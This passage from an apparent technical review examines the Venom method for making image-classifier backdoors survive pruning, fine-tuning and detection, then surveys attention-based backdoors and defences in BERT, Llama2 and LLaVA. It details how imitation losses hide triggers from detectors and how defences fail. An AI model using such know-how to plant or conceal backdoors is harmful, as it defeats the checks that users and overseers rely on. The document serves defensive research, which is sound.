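The selection begins with neurons that respond alike across the target class. Venom divides the clean images of the class into two random groups and pairs each image in one group with each image in the other. For every pair, it computes the cosine similarity of the neuron's two maps:

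cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ · ‖b‖)

The result is 1 if the two maps have the same pattern, even if their strengths differ, and 0 if they share no active positions. For the maps (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24/25 = 0.96. A neuron stays on the list if its average result over all pairs is high enough. Venom makes such a list for every class, not just the target.

Venom then repeats the calculation for the neurons on the target class's list, using images from all classes mixed together. Neurons with a high average respond in much the same way to airplanes, trucks and frogs, so Venom treats them as unimportant for telling the classes apart and drops them. Among the remaining neurons, it gives priority to those that also appear on the lists of many other classes.

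A neuron can satisfy both of the last two steps, even though one rejects neurons that respond alike for every class and the other favours neurons that several classes share. For example, it can have one typical map for airplanes and a different one for birds, so that it appears on both classes' lists while its average similarity over mixed images stays low.

The paper calls the selected neurons crucial for classification, but the procedure measures how consistent their responses are, not how much accuracy would fall without them. Because cosine similarity ignores strength, the procedure would also reject a neuron whose map has the same pattern for every class but is far stronger for airplanes, even though that neuron could help identify airplanes.

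### Why shared neurons protect the backdoor

A toy network might compute its airplane score as the sum of three activations, q + r + p. Neurons q and r respond to airplanes, while p is inactive on clean images. With an ordinary backdoor, (q, r, p) might be (2, 2, 0) for an airplane and (0, 0, 4) for a truck with the trigger, so both score 4. A defender who deletes p reduces the truck's score to 0 and leaves the airplane's at 4.

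Now suppose training gives the triggered truck the same activations as the airplane, (2, 2, 0). Deleting p no longer has any effect. Deleting q and r reduces the truck's score to 0, but also the airplane's, so the defender can't remove the backdoor this way without losing benign accuracy. If q and r also help to identify birds and ships, deleting them lowers accuracy on those classes too, which is why Venom preferentially uses neurons that are important for several classes.

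Fine-tuning on clean data has a similar problem. It can erase an ordinary backdoor because the network gradually loses a response that no benign image uses. But benign airplane images use q and r, so training on them tends to preserve both.

In principle, a defender could still remove the backdoor by changing the earlier layers so that the trigger no longer activates q and r but airplanes do. This is harder than deleting an idle neuron, especially if the defender does not know the trigger.

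### The attention imitation loss

For an input x′ and a randomly chosen clean image r of the target class, the attention imitation loss is

imitation loss = Σ ‖ aₙ(x′)/‖aₙ(x′)‖₂ − cₙ(r)/‖cₙ(r)‖₂ ‖₁

where the sum runs over the neurons n on the decision path. aₙ(x′) is the map of neuron n in the backdoored network, and cₙ(r) is the map of the same neuron in the clean reference model. The subscript 2 marks the ordinary length of a list, as in attention transfer, and the subscript 1 marks the sum of absolute values. For each neuron, then, one divides both maps by their lengths, subtracts one from the other, and adds up the absolute differences.

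Take a neuron whose map has two positions. A triggered truck produces (3, 4) in the backdoored network, and an airplane produces (4, 3) in the clean one. Both maps have length 5, since 3² + 4² = 25. The normalised maps are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), and the loss is

|0.6 − 0.8| + |0.8 − 0.6| = 0.4

If the truck produces (6, 8) instead, dividing the map by its length of 10 again gives (0.6, 0.8), so the loss is still 0.4. If it produces (8, 6), the loss is zero, although the activations are twice as strong as the airplane's.

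The formula implies that the loss does not constrain the overall magnitude of any neuron's response, though the paper does not discuss this. Because each neuron has its own divisor, the loss does not constrain the relative strength of different neurons either. A triggered truck could activate q ten times as strongly as an airplane does, and r half as strongly, without increasing this loss. The classification loss restricts these strengths indirectly, because they affect the class scores, but it does not require them to equal the clean model's. A detector that measures activation strength might therefore find a difference that one comparing normalised maps would miss.

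Because r is chosen at random, the loss does not penalise a backdoored network for giving every triggered image the same map, even if the maps of real airplanes vary. Suppose that half of all airplanes have the normalised map (0.6, 0.8) in the clean model and the other half have (0.8, 0.6). No single map matches both, and the average loss cannot fall below 0.2. A backdoored network reaches that minimum if every triggered image produces (0.6, 0.8). The MMD loss of Xia and colleagues would penalise this mismatch because it compares whole distributions. The choice of decision path limits the problem, because it favours neurons whose maps vary little within the target class.

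### Effects on benign and triggered inputs

Venom applies the imitation loss to every training sample with the target label, including benign airplane images and poisoned samples from other classes. The loss affects these two groups differently.

Learning a backdoor can change how a network processes benign images, which a defender might notice. For benign airplane images, the loss counteracts this change by moving their activations back towards those of airplanes in the clean model. Even for these images, the loss usually compares two different photographs, because Venom picks the reference image at random.

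When a truck image contains the trigger, the loss trains the network to produce activations typical of airplanes instead of those the trigger would otherwise cause. According to the paper, this should leave less for methods that analyse activation maps to detect, and removing the backdoor should reduce benign accuracy more.

Together, the two effects also make the backdoored network's maps for triggered trucks and benign airplanes more similar. If a neuron's normalised maps for a triggered truck and a benign airplane each differ from the same clean reference map by at most 0.1, they differ from each other by at most 0.2. Applying the loss only to triggered trucks would not guarantee this, because the maps for benign airplanes could still move away from the reference.

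### Why the two training tasks compete

*A general approach to enhance the survivability of backdoor attacks* first states its aim as a nested problem: among the networks that best imitate the clean model, find the one with the fewest classification errors. Because that would take too long to solve, Venom minimises a weighted sum:

total loss = ω₁ · loss of the original attack + ω₂ · imitation loss

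In the nested problem, imitation comes first. With the sum, training can sacrifice some imitation whenever this reduces the other term by more.

The two terms are partly compatible. If a truck image with the trigger produces an airplane's activations in a late layer, the layers after it should tend to label the image as an airplane, as the attacker wants. The terms can conflict when the network learns a strong, separate response to the trigger. Such a response is an easy way to reduce the attack's loss, but it increases the imitation loss if it changes the maps on the decision path.

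The original attack's loss is also larger and harder to reduce than the imitation loss, because it covers ordinary classification as well as the backdoor, so it influences training more. The imitation loss involves only a few neurons and levels off sooner. The paper argues that a network trained from random weights therefore learns the backdoor before it has learned to imitate the clean model. To counter this, Venom starts from a partly trained clean network and changes the balance between the two losses during training.

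### What the loss leaves free

Comparing only a few neurons reduces the conflict with the backdoor task but leaves most of the network unconstrained. In the three-neuron example, the imitation loss applies to q and r but not to p, so a triggered truck with activations (2, 2, 4) has the same imitation loss as one with (2, 2, 0). The first truck's airplane score is 8, and if a defender deletes p, the score is still 4, the same as a real airplane's. Such a backdoor could survive pruning, even though p's response to the trigger could reveal it to a detector.

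The loss also places no direct constraint on other layers. Training adjusts the earlier layers so that a triggered truck resembles an airplane on the decision path, but no term requires the two to resemble each other in those earlier layers. Xia and colleagues had found that matching only the last hidden layer left triggered inputs easy to detect at an earlier one. Venom's loss has the same gap, but it differs from theirs in other ways, so their result may not apply to it.

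Venom applies no imitation term to benign trucks and other images outside the target class, so only the original attack's loss governs how the backdoored network processes them. Venom also doesn't compare the weights of the two networks. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026) measures a backdoor's traces in the parameters separately from those in the features, partly by using the influence of individual channels. This influence can differ between two networks even when their normalised maps match.

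## Which defences does a backdoor trained this way survive?

Nearly all the evidence on how well the imitation loss protects a backdoor comes from the paper that introduced the loss. *A general approach to enhance the survivability of backdoor attacks* adds Venom to eight existing attacks and applies eight defences to each, on four combinations of architecture and dataset. This makes 256 comparisons between an ordinary backdoor and the same attack trained with Venom. These comparisons measure survival, and the paper includes far fewer tests of concealment.

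### The attacks and the defences

The larger network, VGG19-BN, was trained on CIFAR-10, the hundred-class CIFAR-100 and images of German traffic signs, while the smaller one, PreActResNet18, was trained only on CIFAR-10. The attacks poisoned 10% of the training images, except for Adap-Blend, which poisoned 0.3%.

Most of the attacks differ in their triggers. BadNets stamps a fixed patch on the image, Blend mixes a faint picture into it, and TrojanNN computes its trigger by working backwards through a trained network. SSBA, Input-aware and WaNet give every image a different trigger. SSBA uses steganography to hide a pattern in the image, Input-aware creates the trigger with a generator network, and WaNet slightly warps the image. LC (label-consistent) puts its trigger only on images that already belong to the target class, so their labels are correct. Adap-Blend, by Qi and colleagues, mixes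 triggered and benign images inside the network.

The eight defences work as follows:

- Fine-tuning continues training on benign samples, in the hope that the network forgets the backdoor.
- NAD, or neural attention distillation, fine-tunes the network with a fine-tuned copy as its teacher.
- I-BAU searches for the image change that most disturbs the network's outputs, trains the network to resist it, and repeats.
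- Neural Cleanse trains the network to ignore the trigger it has reconstructed.
- Fine-pruning deletes dormant neurons, then fine-tunes the remaining network.
- BNP deletes neurons whose values before the activation function have an unusual distribution.
- CLP deletes channels with a high Lipschitz constant, a limit on how much a channel can amplify a change in its input. It calculates this from the weights and needs no data.
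- NPD inserts a small trainable layer that filters out the trigger's signal.

The first seven defences are designed to remove backdoors, although Neural Cleanse acts only if it first detects one. NPD, the eighth, blocks the backdoor without erasing it. None of the eight flags triggered inputs by their activations, so an activation-based detector could still find a backdoor that withstands them all.

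Before any defence, Venom raised the attacks' average success rate from 88.7% to 91.2% and lowered benign accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points.

### What remains after a defence

The table gives the attack success rate after each defence, averaged over the eight attacks and rounded to whole percentages. Figures for the ordinary attacks come before the arrow, and those for the enhanced attacks come after it.

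| Defence | VGG19-BN, CIFAR-10 | VGG19-BN, CIFAR-100 | VGG19-BN, traffic signs | PreActResNet18, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 32 → 77 | 20 → 66 | 43 → 77 | 47 → 66 |
| NAD | 38 → 75 | 22 → 66 | 59 → 79 | 34 → 63 |
| I-BAU | 28 → 55 | 28 → 65 | 26 → 36 | 6 → 31 |
| Neural Cleanse | 38 → 90 | 14 → 63 | 36 → 62 | 48 → 76 |
| Fine-pruning | 43 → 79 | 41 → 60 | 50 → 66 | 26 → 55 |
| BNP | 77 → 82 | 79 → 86 | 79 → 82 | 74 → 83 |
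| CLP | 55 → 55 | 52 → 56 | 49 → 64 | 50 → 50 |
| NPD | 22 → 55 | 13 → 53 | 13 → 42 | 9 → 14 |

On VGG19-BN with CIFAR-10, mean attack success over all defences rose from 41.76% for the ordinary backdoors to 71.03% for the enhanced ones. The defences pushed 21 of 64 ordinary backdoors below 10% attack success, but only 4 of 64 enhanced ones. Benign accuracy after the defences averaged 88.7% for the ordinary attacks and 88.2% for the enhanced ones, so the enhanced backdoors mostly survived in models that still worked well. Enhancing an attack can add little against BNP, because most ordinary attacks already withstand it.

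Part of the gain on CIFAR-100 comes from stronger backdoors. Before any defence, enhanced LC succeeded in 55.8% of attempts and ordinary LC in only 17.2%. A higher success rate after the defence therefore doesn't mean that the defence removed less of the backdoor.

The LC results on CIFAR-10 also help explain why fine-tuning fails. LC poisons only the target class, here airplanes, and the poisoned tenth of the training data is as large as one whole class, so presumably every airplane in the training data carried the trigger. The ordinary network learned the trigger instead of the airplane and recognised only 1.0% of untriggered airplanes, while the enhanced network recognised 1.2%.

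Fine-tuning taught the ordinary network to recognise 88.2% of airplanes, and its attack success rate fell from 99.5% to 26.6%. The enhanced network also relearned airplanes, but its attack success rate settled at 85.7%. This fits the idea that the backdoor and the target class share neurons. It is an odd example of a hidden backdoor, though, because anyone who checked each class's accuracy would have rejected both networks before fine-tuning.

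Fine-pruning gave similar results. Deleting 60% of the neurons in the chosen layer removed the ordinary TrojanNN backdoor, but the enhanced version still succeeded almost every time after 90% were deleted.

The enhanced backdoor also survived defences better than the ordinary one in a small face recognition trial, which used 500 people and tested only BadNets. After fine-pruning, the attack success rate was 75.8% for the enhanced backdoor and 11.0% for the ordinary one. After fine-tuning, the rates were 41.2% and 3.0%.

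### The survivability score

The paper summarises its results with an attack survivability rate, which rose from 39.10% to 62.45% over all four combinations. The score depends on whether the defence lowers benign accuracy by more than 10 percentage points:

drop of at most 10 points: score = 0.95 · S + 0.05 · (0.10 − d)/(1 − B + 0.10)

larger drop: score = 0.50 · S + 0.50 · (d − 0.10)/(B − 0.10)

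S is the attack success rate after the defence, B is benign accuracy before it, and d is the drop in benign accuracy, which is negative if accuracy rises. For enhanced BadNets under fine-tuning, on VGG19-BN with CIFAR-10, benign accuracy rose from 90.12% to 90.30% and S was 71.77%. The score is

0.95 × 0.7177 + 0.05 × 0.1018/0.1988 = 0.6818 + 0.0256 = 0.7074

or 70.74%, as the paper reports. The second term is small, so within the 10-point limit the score is close to the attack success rate.

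Beyond that limit, any damage the defence does to the model raises the attack's score. The reasoning is that a defender would reject the ruined model and keep using the backdoored one. But a defender could also try another defence or discard the model.

With the traffic signs, I-BAU reduced ordinary LC's attack success rate to 0.00% and benign accuracy from 97.82% to 5.29%, which gives a score of 46.99% (0.50 × 0.8253/0.8782). Enhanced LC scored lower, at 43.68%, even though its backdoor still succeeded in 41.74% of attempts and the model's benign accuracy was 97.59%.

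The score also drops abruptly when the loss of accuracy passes 10 points, which the paper does not discuss. An attack that still succeeds 80% of the time scores about 76% if accuracy falls by slightly less than 10 points, and about 40% if it falls by slightly more. Attacks with very different success rates can therefore get similar scores. Under CLP on CIFAR-10, ordinary WaNet scored 43.24% with an attack success rate of 81.43%, because benign accuracy had fallen by 13.8 points. Enhanced WaNet scored 43.03% with an attack success rate of only 42.94%, because accuracy had not fallen.

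These oddities barely affect the overall averages. Averaged over all four combinations, the plain attack success rate after defence rose from 39.1% to 63.4%, almost the same as the score. For single attacks, the attack success rate and benign accuracy are more informative when read separately.

*BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark for backdoor attacks and defences, also reports a third measure, robust accuracy, which is the share of triggered images that receive their original label. The Venom results do not include this measure. It would help because a defence may stop a model from labelling a triggered truck as an airplane without getting the model to label it as a truck.

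### Where Venom fails

CLP is the clearest exception. On VGG19-BN with CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate under CLP barely changed, from 55.22% to 55.11%, because large increases for some attacks offset large decreases for others. The rate rose from 0.01% to 64.42% for LC and from 79.58% to 97.81% for Blend, but fell from 34.03% to 3.02% for BadNets, from 43.91% to 3.92% for Input-aware, and from 81.43% to 42.94% for WaNet.

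For enhanced BadNets, CLP reduced benign accuracy from 90.1% to 73.1%, so the attacker could still argue that the defence had ruined the model. That argument doesn't apply to Input-aware, because CLP almost completely removed the backdoor and left benign accuracy at 84.8%, within the paper's own limit. For these attacks, training with Venom made the backdoor easier to remove.

The paper doesn't explain the failures. One possible reason is that CLP inspects only the weights, which Venom's loss doesn't constrain directly. The channel influence measured in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* is a bound on the same Lipschitz constant that CLP uses, but Venom isn't among the ten attacks in that study.

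*Mellivora Capensis* (2024) tested CLP against three other attacks, including Adap-Blend, that tie a backdoor to normal behaviour. CLP also protected well against these, but accuracy on clean inputs clearly fell.

NPD was another partial exception. On VGG19-BN with CIFAR-10, it reduced the attack success rate of Input-aware to 50.12% without Venom and 15.30% with it, although most other attacks kept higher success rates with Venom than without. On PreActResNet18, NPD reduced six of the eight Venom-enhanced attacks to below 17%. On the traffic signs, I-BAU reduced the enhanced versions of BadNets, Input-aware and WaNet to below 1%.

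Whether a backdoor survives can depend more on the network's architecture than on the defence. On VGG19-BN with CIFAR-10, ordinary TrojanNN had an attack success rate of 7.9% after fine-tuning, while TrojanNN enhanced with Venom had one of 97.0%. On PreActResNet18, with the same data and defence, the rates were 3.8% and 3.2%. The same contrast appears with NAD. The paper reports one figure for each combination and no spread over repeated training runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Still, the enhanced attack's success rate after fine-tuning differed by more than 90 points between the two networks, which suggests that Venom's protection does not carry over reliably from one network to another.

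### Escaping Neural Cleanse

The broadest evidence on detection comes from tests of Neural Cleanse, which checks for a target class. The paper reports that, on VGG19-BN with CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse detected only two of the eight enhanced attacks, BadNets and LC.

Two of the six attacks that escaped Neural Cleanse with Venom, Blend and SSBA, apparently escape without it too. When Neural Cleanse finds no backdoor, it leaves the network unchanged, so benign accuracy and attack success stay exactly the same, as the tables show for ordinary Blend and SSBA. Venom therefore hid at most four attacks that Neural Cleanse would otherwise have caught. The number may be lower, because the paper counts enhanced Input-aware among the six even though its attack success rate fell from 95.52% to 93.47%. That change suggests Neural Cleanse found a backdoor and modified the network.

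If unchanged figures reliably indicate escape, the other combinations are less favourable to Venom. Only two enhanced attacks have unchanged figures on CIFAR-100 and only one on the traffic signs, while no ordinary attack does on either. On PreActResNet18, two enhanced attacks and two ordinary ones have unchanged figures, so there is no sign that Venom helped there.

A backdoor enhanced with Venom could survive Neural Cleanse even after being detected. On CIFAR-10, the trigger that Neural Cleanse reconstructed for ordinary BadNets lay in the bottom right corner, like the real one. For BadNets enhanced with Venom, the reconstructed trigger had a different shape and position, so the network learned to ignore the wrong pattern. The attack success rate after the defence was 67.7%, compared with 14.2% for ordinary BadNets. Neural Cleanse works from outputs, so passing its check is little evidence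 about activations.

### One attack against four activation-based detectors

Venom's only published test against activation-based detectors uses Adap-Blend, an attack that Qi and colleagues had designed to evade such detectors. The table shows the share of poisoned images that each detector removed on VGG19-BN with CIFAR-10. The Venom paper reports similar results for the other three combinations of network and dataset.

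| Detector | Ordinary Blend | Ordinary Adap-Blend | Enhanced Adap-Blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 62.86% | 0.67% | 14.67% |
| Activation clustering | 0.00% | 1.33% | 0.00% |
| SCAn | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| SPECTRE | 86.47% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Activation clustering and SCAn missed even ordinary Blend, which has no protection against them, so their failure on Adap-Blend is not evidence that it hides the backdoor. The paper doesn't explain why they missed Blend. Clustering may have failed because of the high poisoning rate, as in Tamang's test with 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned.

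The spectral signatures defence caught more poisoned images when Venom was added to the Adap-Blend attack. At a poisoning rate of 0.3%, CIFAR-10 contains 150 poisoned images, of which the defence removed one without Venom and 22 with it. The published percentages are consistent with a filter that discards 225 images from each class. Discarding that many at random would remove about seven poisoned images, which is more than the defence caught without Venom but fewer than it caught with it. Most of the poisoned images still got through with Venom, and one pair of networks is too few to show whether the increase is systematic.

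The paper concludes that Venom's effect is independent of the original attack's resistance to such detectors, so an attacker can combine the two. The Adap-Blend results roughly support this, apart from the rise under spectral signatures. They do not show that Venom hides anything by itself, because the paper does not test whether spectral signatures and SPECTRE, which can both detect plain Blend, still detect it when Venom is added.

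### Similarity inside the network

The paper also compares the networks' internal activity in three ways. The first is Grad-CAM, which draws a heat map of the image regions that contributed most to a classification. It weights each channel's activation map by that channel's effect on the class score, then adds the maps together. The hottest region was the trigger for ordinary BadNets and Input-aware, but the object in the picture for the enhanced versions.

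A defender who searches for triggers with such heat maps could therefore miss these triggers. But the trigger still determines the output, since the network would label the image normally without it. The paper shows only example images for these two attacks. Grad-CAM also usually uses the last convolutional layer, which is where Venom matches neurons.

The second comparison covers the ten neurons on the decision path. It measures the cosine similarity between each neuron's activations for triggered images in the backdoored network and for clean images in the clean model. Similarity was fairly low for ordinary BadNets and very high for enhanced BadNets.

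This mainly confirms that training reduced the imitation loss. That loss pushed those ten neurons towards the clean model, and cosine similarity, like the loss, does not depend on activation strength. The last convolutional layer of VGG19 has 512 channels, so the comparison leaves out 502 of them, as well as every other layer, and a detector could use any of these.

Even on the ten neurons, the match may involve very little information. If the 32-by-32-pixel images enter VGG19 at their original size, repeated shrinking leaves only 2-by-2 positions in that layer, so each neuron's map has four numbers. Two such maps can agree closely even when the images and the rest of the network's response to them are very different.

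The third comparison uses centered kernel alignment (CKA) and covers more than the trained neurons. For a set of inputs, CKA measures how similar each pair's activations are in one layer, then compares these similarities with those in another layer. A high value means the two layers arrange the inputs in a similar way, even if their individual neurons differ. On PreActResNet18, ordinary BadNets differed visibly from the clean model in the deep convolutional layers. Enhanced BadNets showed blocks of similar layers, much like those in the clean model, and the resemblance extended to layers near the matched one.

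This is better evidence of a general resemblance, but it does not rule out a detectable difference. The paper doesn't state whether the inputs in this comparison contained the trigger. If they did not, the result covers only how the network processes benign images. CKA also ignores overall scale and summarises a whole layer in one number, which a strong response in a few channels might barely change.

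CLP reduced the attack success of enhanced BadNets on PreActResNet18 from 95.9% to 8.0%, but benign accuracy also dropped from 89.9% to 60.2%. Its calculation on the weights still selected channels that the backdoor needed, despite the network's resemblance to the clean model. The loss of accuracy suggests that the network also used some of these channels to classify benign images, as Venom is designed to ensure.

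### Which parts of Venom matter

The paper tested which parts of Venom produce the gain by removing or changing one at a time. These tests used VGG19-BN with CIFAR-10, where the survivability score averaged 41.1% for ordinary attacks and 69.7% for the full version of Venom.

Matching more layers made the backdoor less durable. The average score fell by 10.6 points with two layers, 10.5 with three and 8.0 with four. The paper's explanation is that losses on different layers pull the training in conflicting directions. Xia and colleagues needed to match three depths to escape detectors at each of them, but they used a different loss and had a different goal, so the two findings don't contradict each other. The results suggest that an attacker who uses Venom can't extend the match to more layers and expect the same durability.

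Choosing ten neurons at random from the same layer, instead of by decision path, kept about three-fifths of the full method's gain. The average score was 58.8%, which is 17.7 points above the ordinary attacks. Increasing the number of neurons from 10 to as many as 150 made little difference for most attacks.

The training procedure had a larger effect. Keeping the two losses at fixed, equal weights lowered the average score by 18.9 points. Starting from random weights instead of a partly trained clean network lowered it by 10.3 points according to the paper's text, or 12.5 according to its table. In that test, enhanced Input-aware scored 16.1%, below the ordinary attack's 28.4%.

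The paper does not train a backdoor from the partly trained clean network without the imitation loss, so we can't tell how much the starting point achieves alone. The starting point can't explain the whole gain, because the method still beat the ordinary attacks on average when it started from random weights.

Durability alone doesn't show that an attacker matched a network's activations to clean ones, because other training methods can also make backdoors durable. *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors* (2024) reports that fine-tuning moves a backdoored network's parameters into a region where the backdoor no longer works. To counter this, its method splits training into two successive tasks and uses techniques from continual learning, which aims to preserve old skills while a network learns new ones. The method also searches for flat regions, where small changes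 to the parameters have little effect on the loss. Several existing attacks withstood fine-tuning better after this training.

### Later defences

As of October 2026, there appears to be no published test of a later defence against Venom, and no later version of the paper. The paper proposes one defence, adding small random changes to the weights. This assumes that far fewer neurons serve the backdoor than ordinary classification, so the backdoor would fail first. That assumption may not hold for Venom, because its backdoor shares neurons with ordinary classification. The paper didn't test the defence and notes that the right amount of noise would be hard to find.

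Two newer defences work differently from the eight tested. *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense via Activation Space Manipulation* (Amula, Samavedam and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes a network with a loss that penalises its activations for moving in the direction associated with the trigger. *Logit Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (2026) focuses on the class scores and also covers backdoors that stay inactive until someone compresses the model. It is unknown whether either would remove a backdoor trained with Venom.

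Results from other attacks are a poor guide to which defences such a backdoor survives. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences, ran more than 3,000 experiments, and found that how well a defence worked varied substantially with the dataset, architecture and attack. More than 73% of the defences they reviewed were tested on CIFAR-10 or the handwritten digits of MNIST, while only about a fifth of the papers used the much larger ImageNet-1K. Venom's tests have the same limitation, since all the main results come from small images.

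The closest later experiment, in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026), tests a different activation-matching attack. The paper proposes a defence for people who train a network on data they do not trust. During training, the defence steers the features of poisoned and benign samples into separate branches of the network. To test it, the researchers built an attack that makes the features of poisoned samples resemble benign ones. On CIFAR-10, the attack's success rate was 80.84% without the defence and 1.90% with it. Benign accuracy was only 75.58% without the defence and 90.03% with it.

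The researchers attribute the attack's failure to the defender training a network without the attacker's loss. That loss had produced the resemblance, and the defender's network lacked it. Venom's victims instead receive a network that is already trained. A customer of a training service could still train a new one on their own clean dataset, but would then have to do the computation they had hoped to avoid.

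## Can attention in a transformer be hidden in the same way?

Venom and most of the other attacks described so far match activations in convolutional networks. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models and many image models, also compute attention weights, which determine how much each part of the input draws on the others. A trigger can change these weights, so a detector can look for the change and an attacker can try to prevent it.

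### Why a trigger draws attention

A transformer splits its input into tokens, such as words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a list of numbers. An attention head updates a token by comparing its "query" with the "key" of every token in the input. Queries and keys are shorter lists that the head computes from the tokens. Each comparison gives a score s, and the head turns the scores into weights:

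weight of token j = exp(sⱼ) / Σ exp(sₖ)

The sum runs over all tokens, so the weights add up to 1. The head then takes a weighted average of the tokens' "values", a third set of lists, and uses the result to update the token.

Suppose the three-token text "great film tq" contains the trigger "tq", and a head updating "film" gives "great" a score of 2, "film" 1 and "tq" 0. The attention weights are then 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If backdoor training raises the score of "tq" to 3, the weights become 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67. The two ordinary words lose attention although their scores have not changed.

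Attention maps in convolutional networks are only summaries of activations, which the network never uses. Transformer attention is a step in the network's calculation, and Venom's attention imitation loss doesn't involve it.

Lyu (2025), in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, calls the shift of attention towards a trigger "attention focus drifting". In one example, a head attends mostly to "brilliant" in a benign film review, but to the trigger word "entirely" when it is present. This is probably because the trigger alone predicts the target label, so a backdoored model needs little else from the text.

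*Attention-Enhancing Backdoor Attacks Against BERT-based Models* (Lyu, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect in BERT, a language model, trained to classify the sentiment of short texts. Averaged over all heads, a trigger token received an attention weight of 0.125 in the backdoored model and 0.042 in a clean one. The difference came mainly from a few heads. In the 1% of heads with the most concentrated attention, the trigger received 0.890 in the backdoored model and 0.210 in the clean one. On benign texts, the two models' averages were almost identical (0.040 and 0.039).

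### The Trojan Attention Loss

Lyu and colleagues used this finding to make backdoors stronger. Their Trojan Attention Loss is the opposite of a matching loss, because it rewards a difference between triggered and benign inputs. During training it picks some heads at random in each layer and adds the term

attention loss = −(average weight that tokens give to the trigger in these heads)

to the ordinary losses on benign and poisoned samples. Minimising it moves as much attention as possible to the trigger. The term doesn't apply to benign samples.

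The gain was largest when the attacker poisoned only 1% of the data and left all labels correct. With a rare word as the trigger, the attack success rate on BERT rose from 21.8% to 100%, and benign accuracy went from 90.1% to 91.2%. With an inserted sentence, the attack success rate rose from 57.6% to 100%. The gain was smaller for triggers based on writing style or sentence structure.

Such a backdoor can be hard to find, even for a detector that examines attention. Lyu and colleagues tested AttenTD, which adds neutral words to texts and looks for unusual attention. It classified 50% of the models correctly for seven of the ten attacks they enhanced, and 67% for the other three. All the published scores are multiples of one twelfth, which suggests that each test used only about a dozen models.

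Lyu and colleagues explain that AttenTD tries a fixed set of words and cannot produce complex or rare triggers. The model's attention stays normal unless AttenTD tries the right trigger, which it never does, so the attack escapes detection even though it enlarges the internal difference. They think a method that reconstructed triggers from unusual attention would most likely expose these models.

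### Placing the trigger where the model already looks

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each as a token. An additional classification token collects information from the patches, and the model predicts the image's class from that token. Earlier attacks on these models often used triggers designed to attract as much attention as possible. *Attention-Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers* (Wang, Wang and Jing, 2025) presents an attack called AIBA that puts the trigger where the model's attention already is.

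AIBA traces attention through the layers to find the patches in each image that most influence the classification token. It adds the same faint pattern to 24 of the 196 patches. Training then alternates between adjusting the pattern and adjusting the model, so that images with the pattern receive the target label. No term in the loss penalises a change in attention. Instead, Wang and colleagues rely on the trigger's position and on no longer rewarding it for attracting attention.

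The attention residual is the sum of the absolute differences between an image's attention maps with and without the trigger, averaged over many images. On ImageNet with the DeiT-Base model, the AIBA attack had a residual of 0.078 and a success rate of 99.97%. Three earlier attacks designed for vision transformers had residuals between 0.399 and 0.503.

WaNet, which isn't designed to control attention, had an even smaller residual of 0.011, with an attack success rate of 93.8%. AIBA did better than WaNet on a second measure, which gives more weight to large local differences. So whether an attack hides its effect on attention depends partly on the measure used.

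Two defences for vision transformers failed against AIBA, but the tests were not very demanding. The first defence covers the patches that receive the most attention. Covering 16 patches reduced the attack success rate only to 85.2%, and it lowered benign accuracy from 81.5% to 77.5%. The trigger occupies 24 patches, so at least eight remained visible.

The second defence drops patches at random and flags an image if its predicted label changes unusually often. It flagged between 1.7% and 3.8% of triggered images, but between 9.0% and 10.8% of benign ones, so predictions for triggered images were apparently more stable. The two groups still differ, but in the opposite direction from the one the defence assumes.

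### When attention heads become alike

A detector can also compare attention heads with each other. Normally, different heads attend to different parts of a text. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that a trigger makes many heads attend to the same tokens.

Suppose one head gives "great", "film" and "tq" the weights (0.67, 0.24, 0.09), and another gives them (0.24, 0.67, 0.09). The cosine similarity of the two lists is 0.64. If the trigger changes the weights to (0.07, 0.03, 0.90) and (0.03, 0.07, 0.90), the similarity rises to 0.998.

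Jin and colleagues put three kinds of backdoor into Llama2, an open language model. For each attention head, they recorded how strongly the generated tokens attended to the prompt tokens, then measured the similarity between every pair of heads. The table shows the 99th percentile of these similarities.

| Attack | Benign inputs | Triggered inputs |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.915 | 0.992 |
| HiddenKiller | 0.885 | 0.972 |
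| CBA | 0.930 | 0.995 |

HiddenKiller's trigger is a sentence structure rather than a particular word, so the signal doesn't require one conspicuous token. However, the comparison doesn't include a clean model reading the same triggered texts, so some of the increase might come from the texts' unusual wording.

The proposed defence monitors incoming texts and repairs the model when one causes unusually high similarity. It needs no prior knowledge of the trigger, but it can't act until a triggered text arrives. The repair also uses matching, since it trains suspicious heads to reproduce the average attention of heads that seem safe. It then fine-tunes the model on a few benign samples.

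The main experiments measure this repair and don't report detection or false-alarm rates. In sentiment and topic classification with Llama2, the repair cut attack success rates from 76–89% to 18–30%. For BadNets on BERT's sentiment task, the success rate was 53.4% after fine-tuning alone, 18.4% after matching alone, and 11.2% after both. This supports the idea that these backdoors depend on attention. Jin and colleagues' main tests don't include an attacker who trains the heads to stay different.

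Attention signatures also play a part in *Trigger in the Haystack*, a scanner for backdoored models that Bullwinkel and colleagues presented in 2026.

### CleanSight

*Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct test of whether an attacker can hide attention. A vision-language model describes images or answers questions about them. An image encoder extracts features from the image, and a small network called an adapter turns them into visual tokens, which a language model processes along with the words of the prompt.

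In the main experiments, the attacker fine-tunes only the adapter of the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 on 3,000 examples, half of which contain a trigger. An image with the trigger makes the model answer "You have been hacked lol." or insert that phrase into its answer.

In the middle layers of such models, visual tokens usually receive far less attention than the text. Zhang and colleagues found that a trigger reverses this, which they call "attention stealing". To test whether the backdoor depends on this effect, they gradually evened out the generated answer's attention to the visual tokens. When it was completely even, the backdoor stopped working, although the trigger was still in the image.

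Their defence, CleanSight, first computes a ratio for each head in three middle layers:

ratio = attention to visual tokens / attention to prompt tokens

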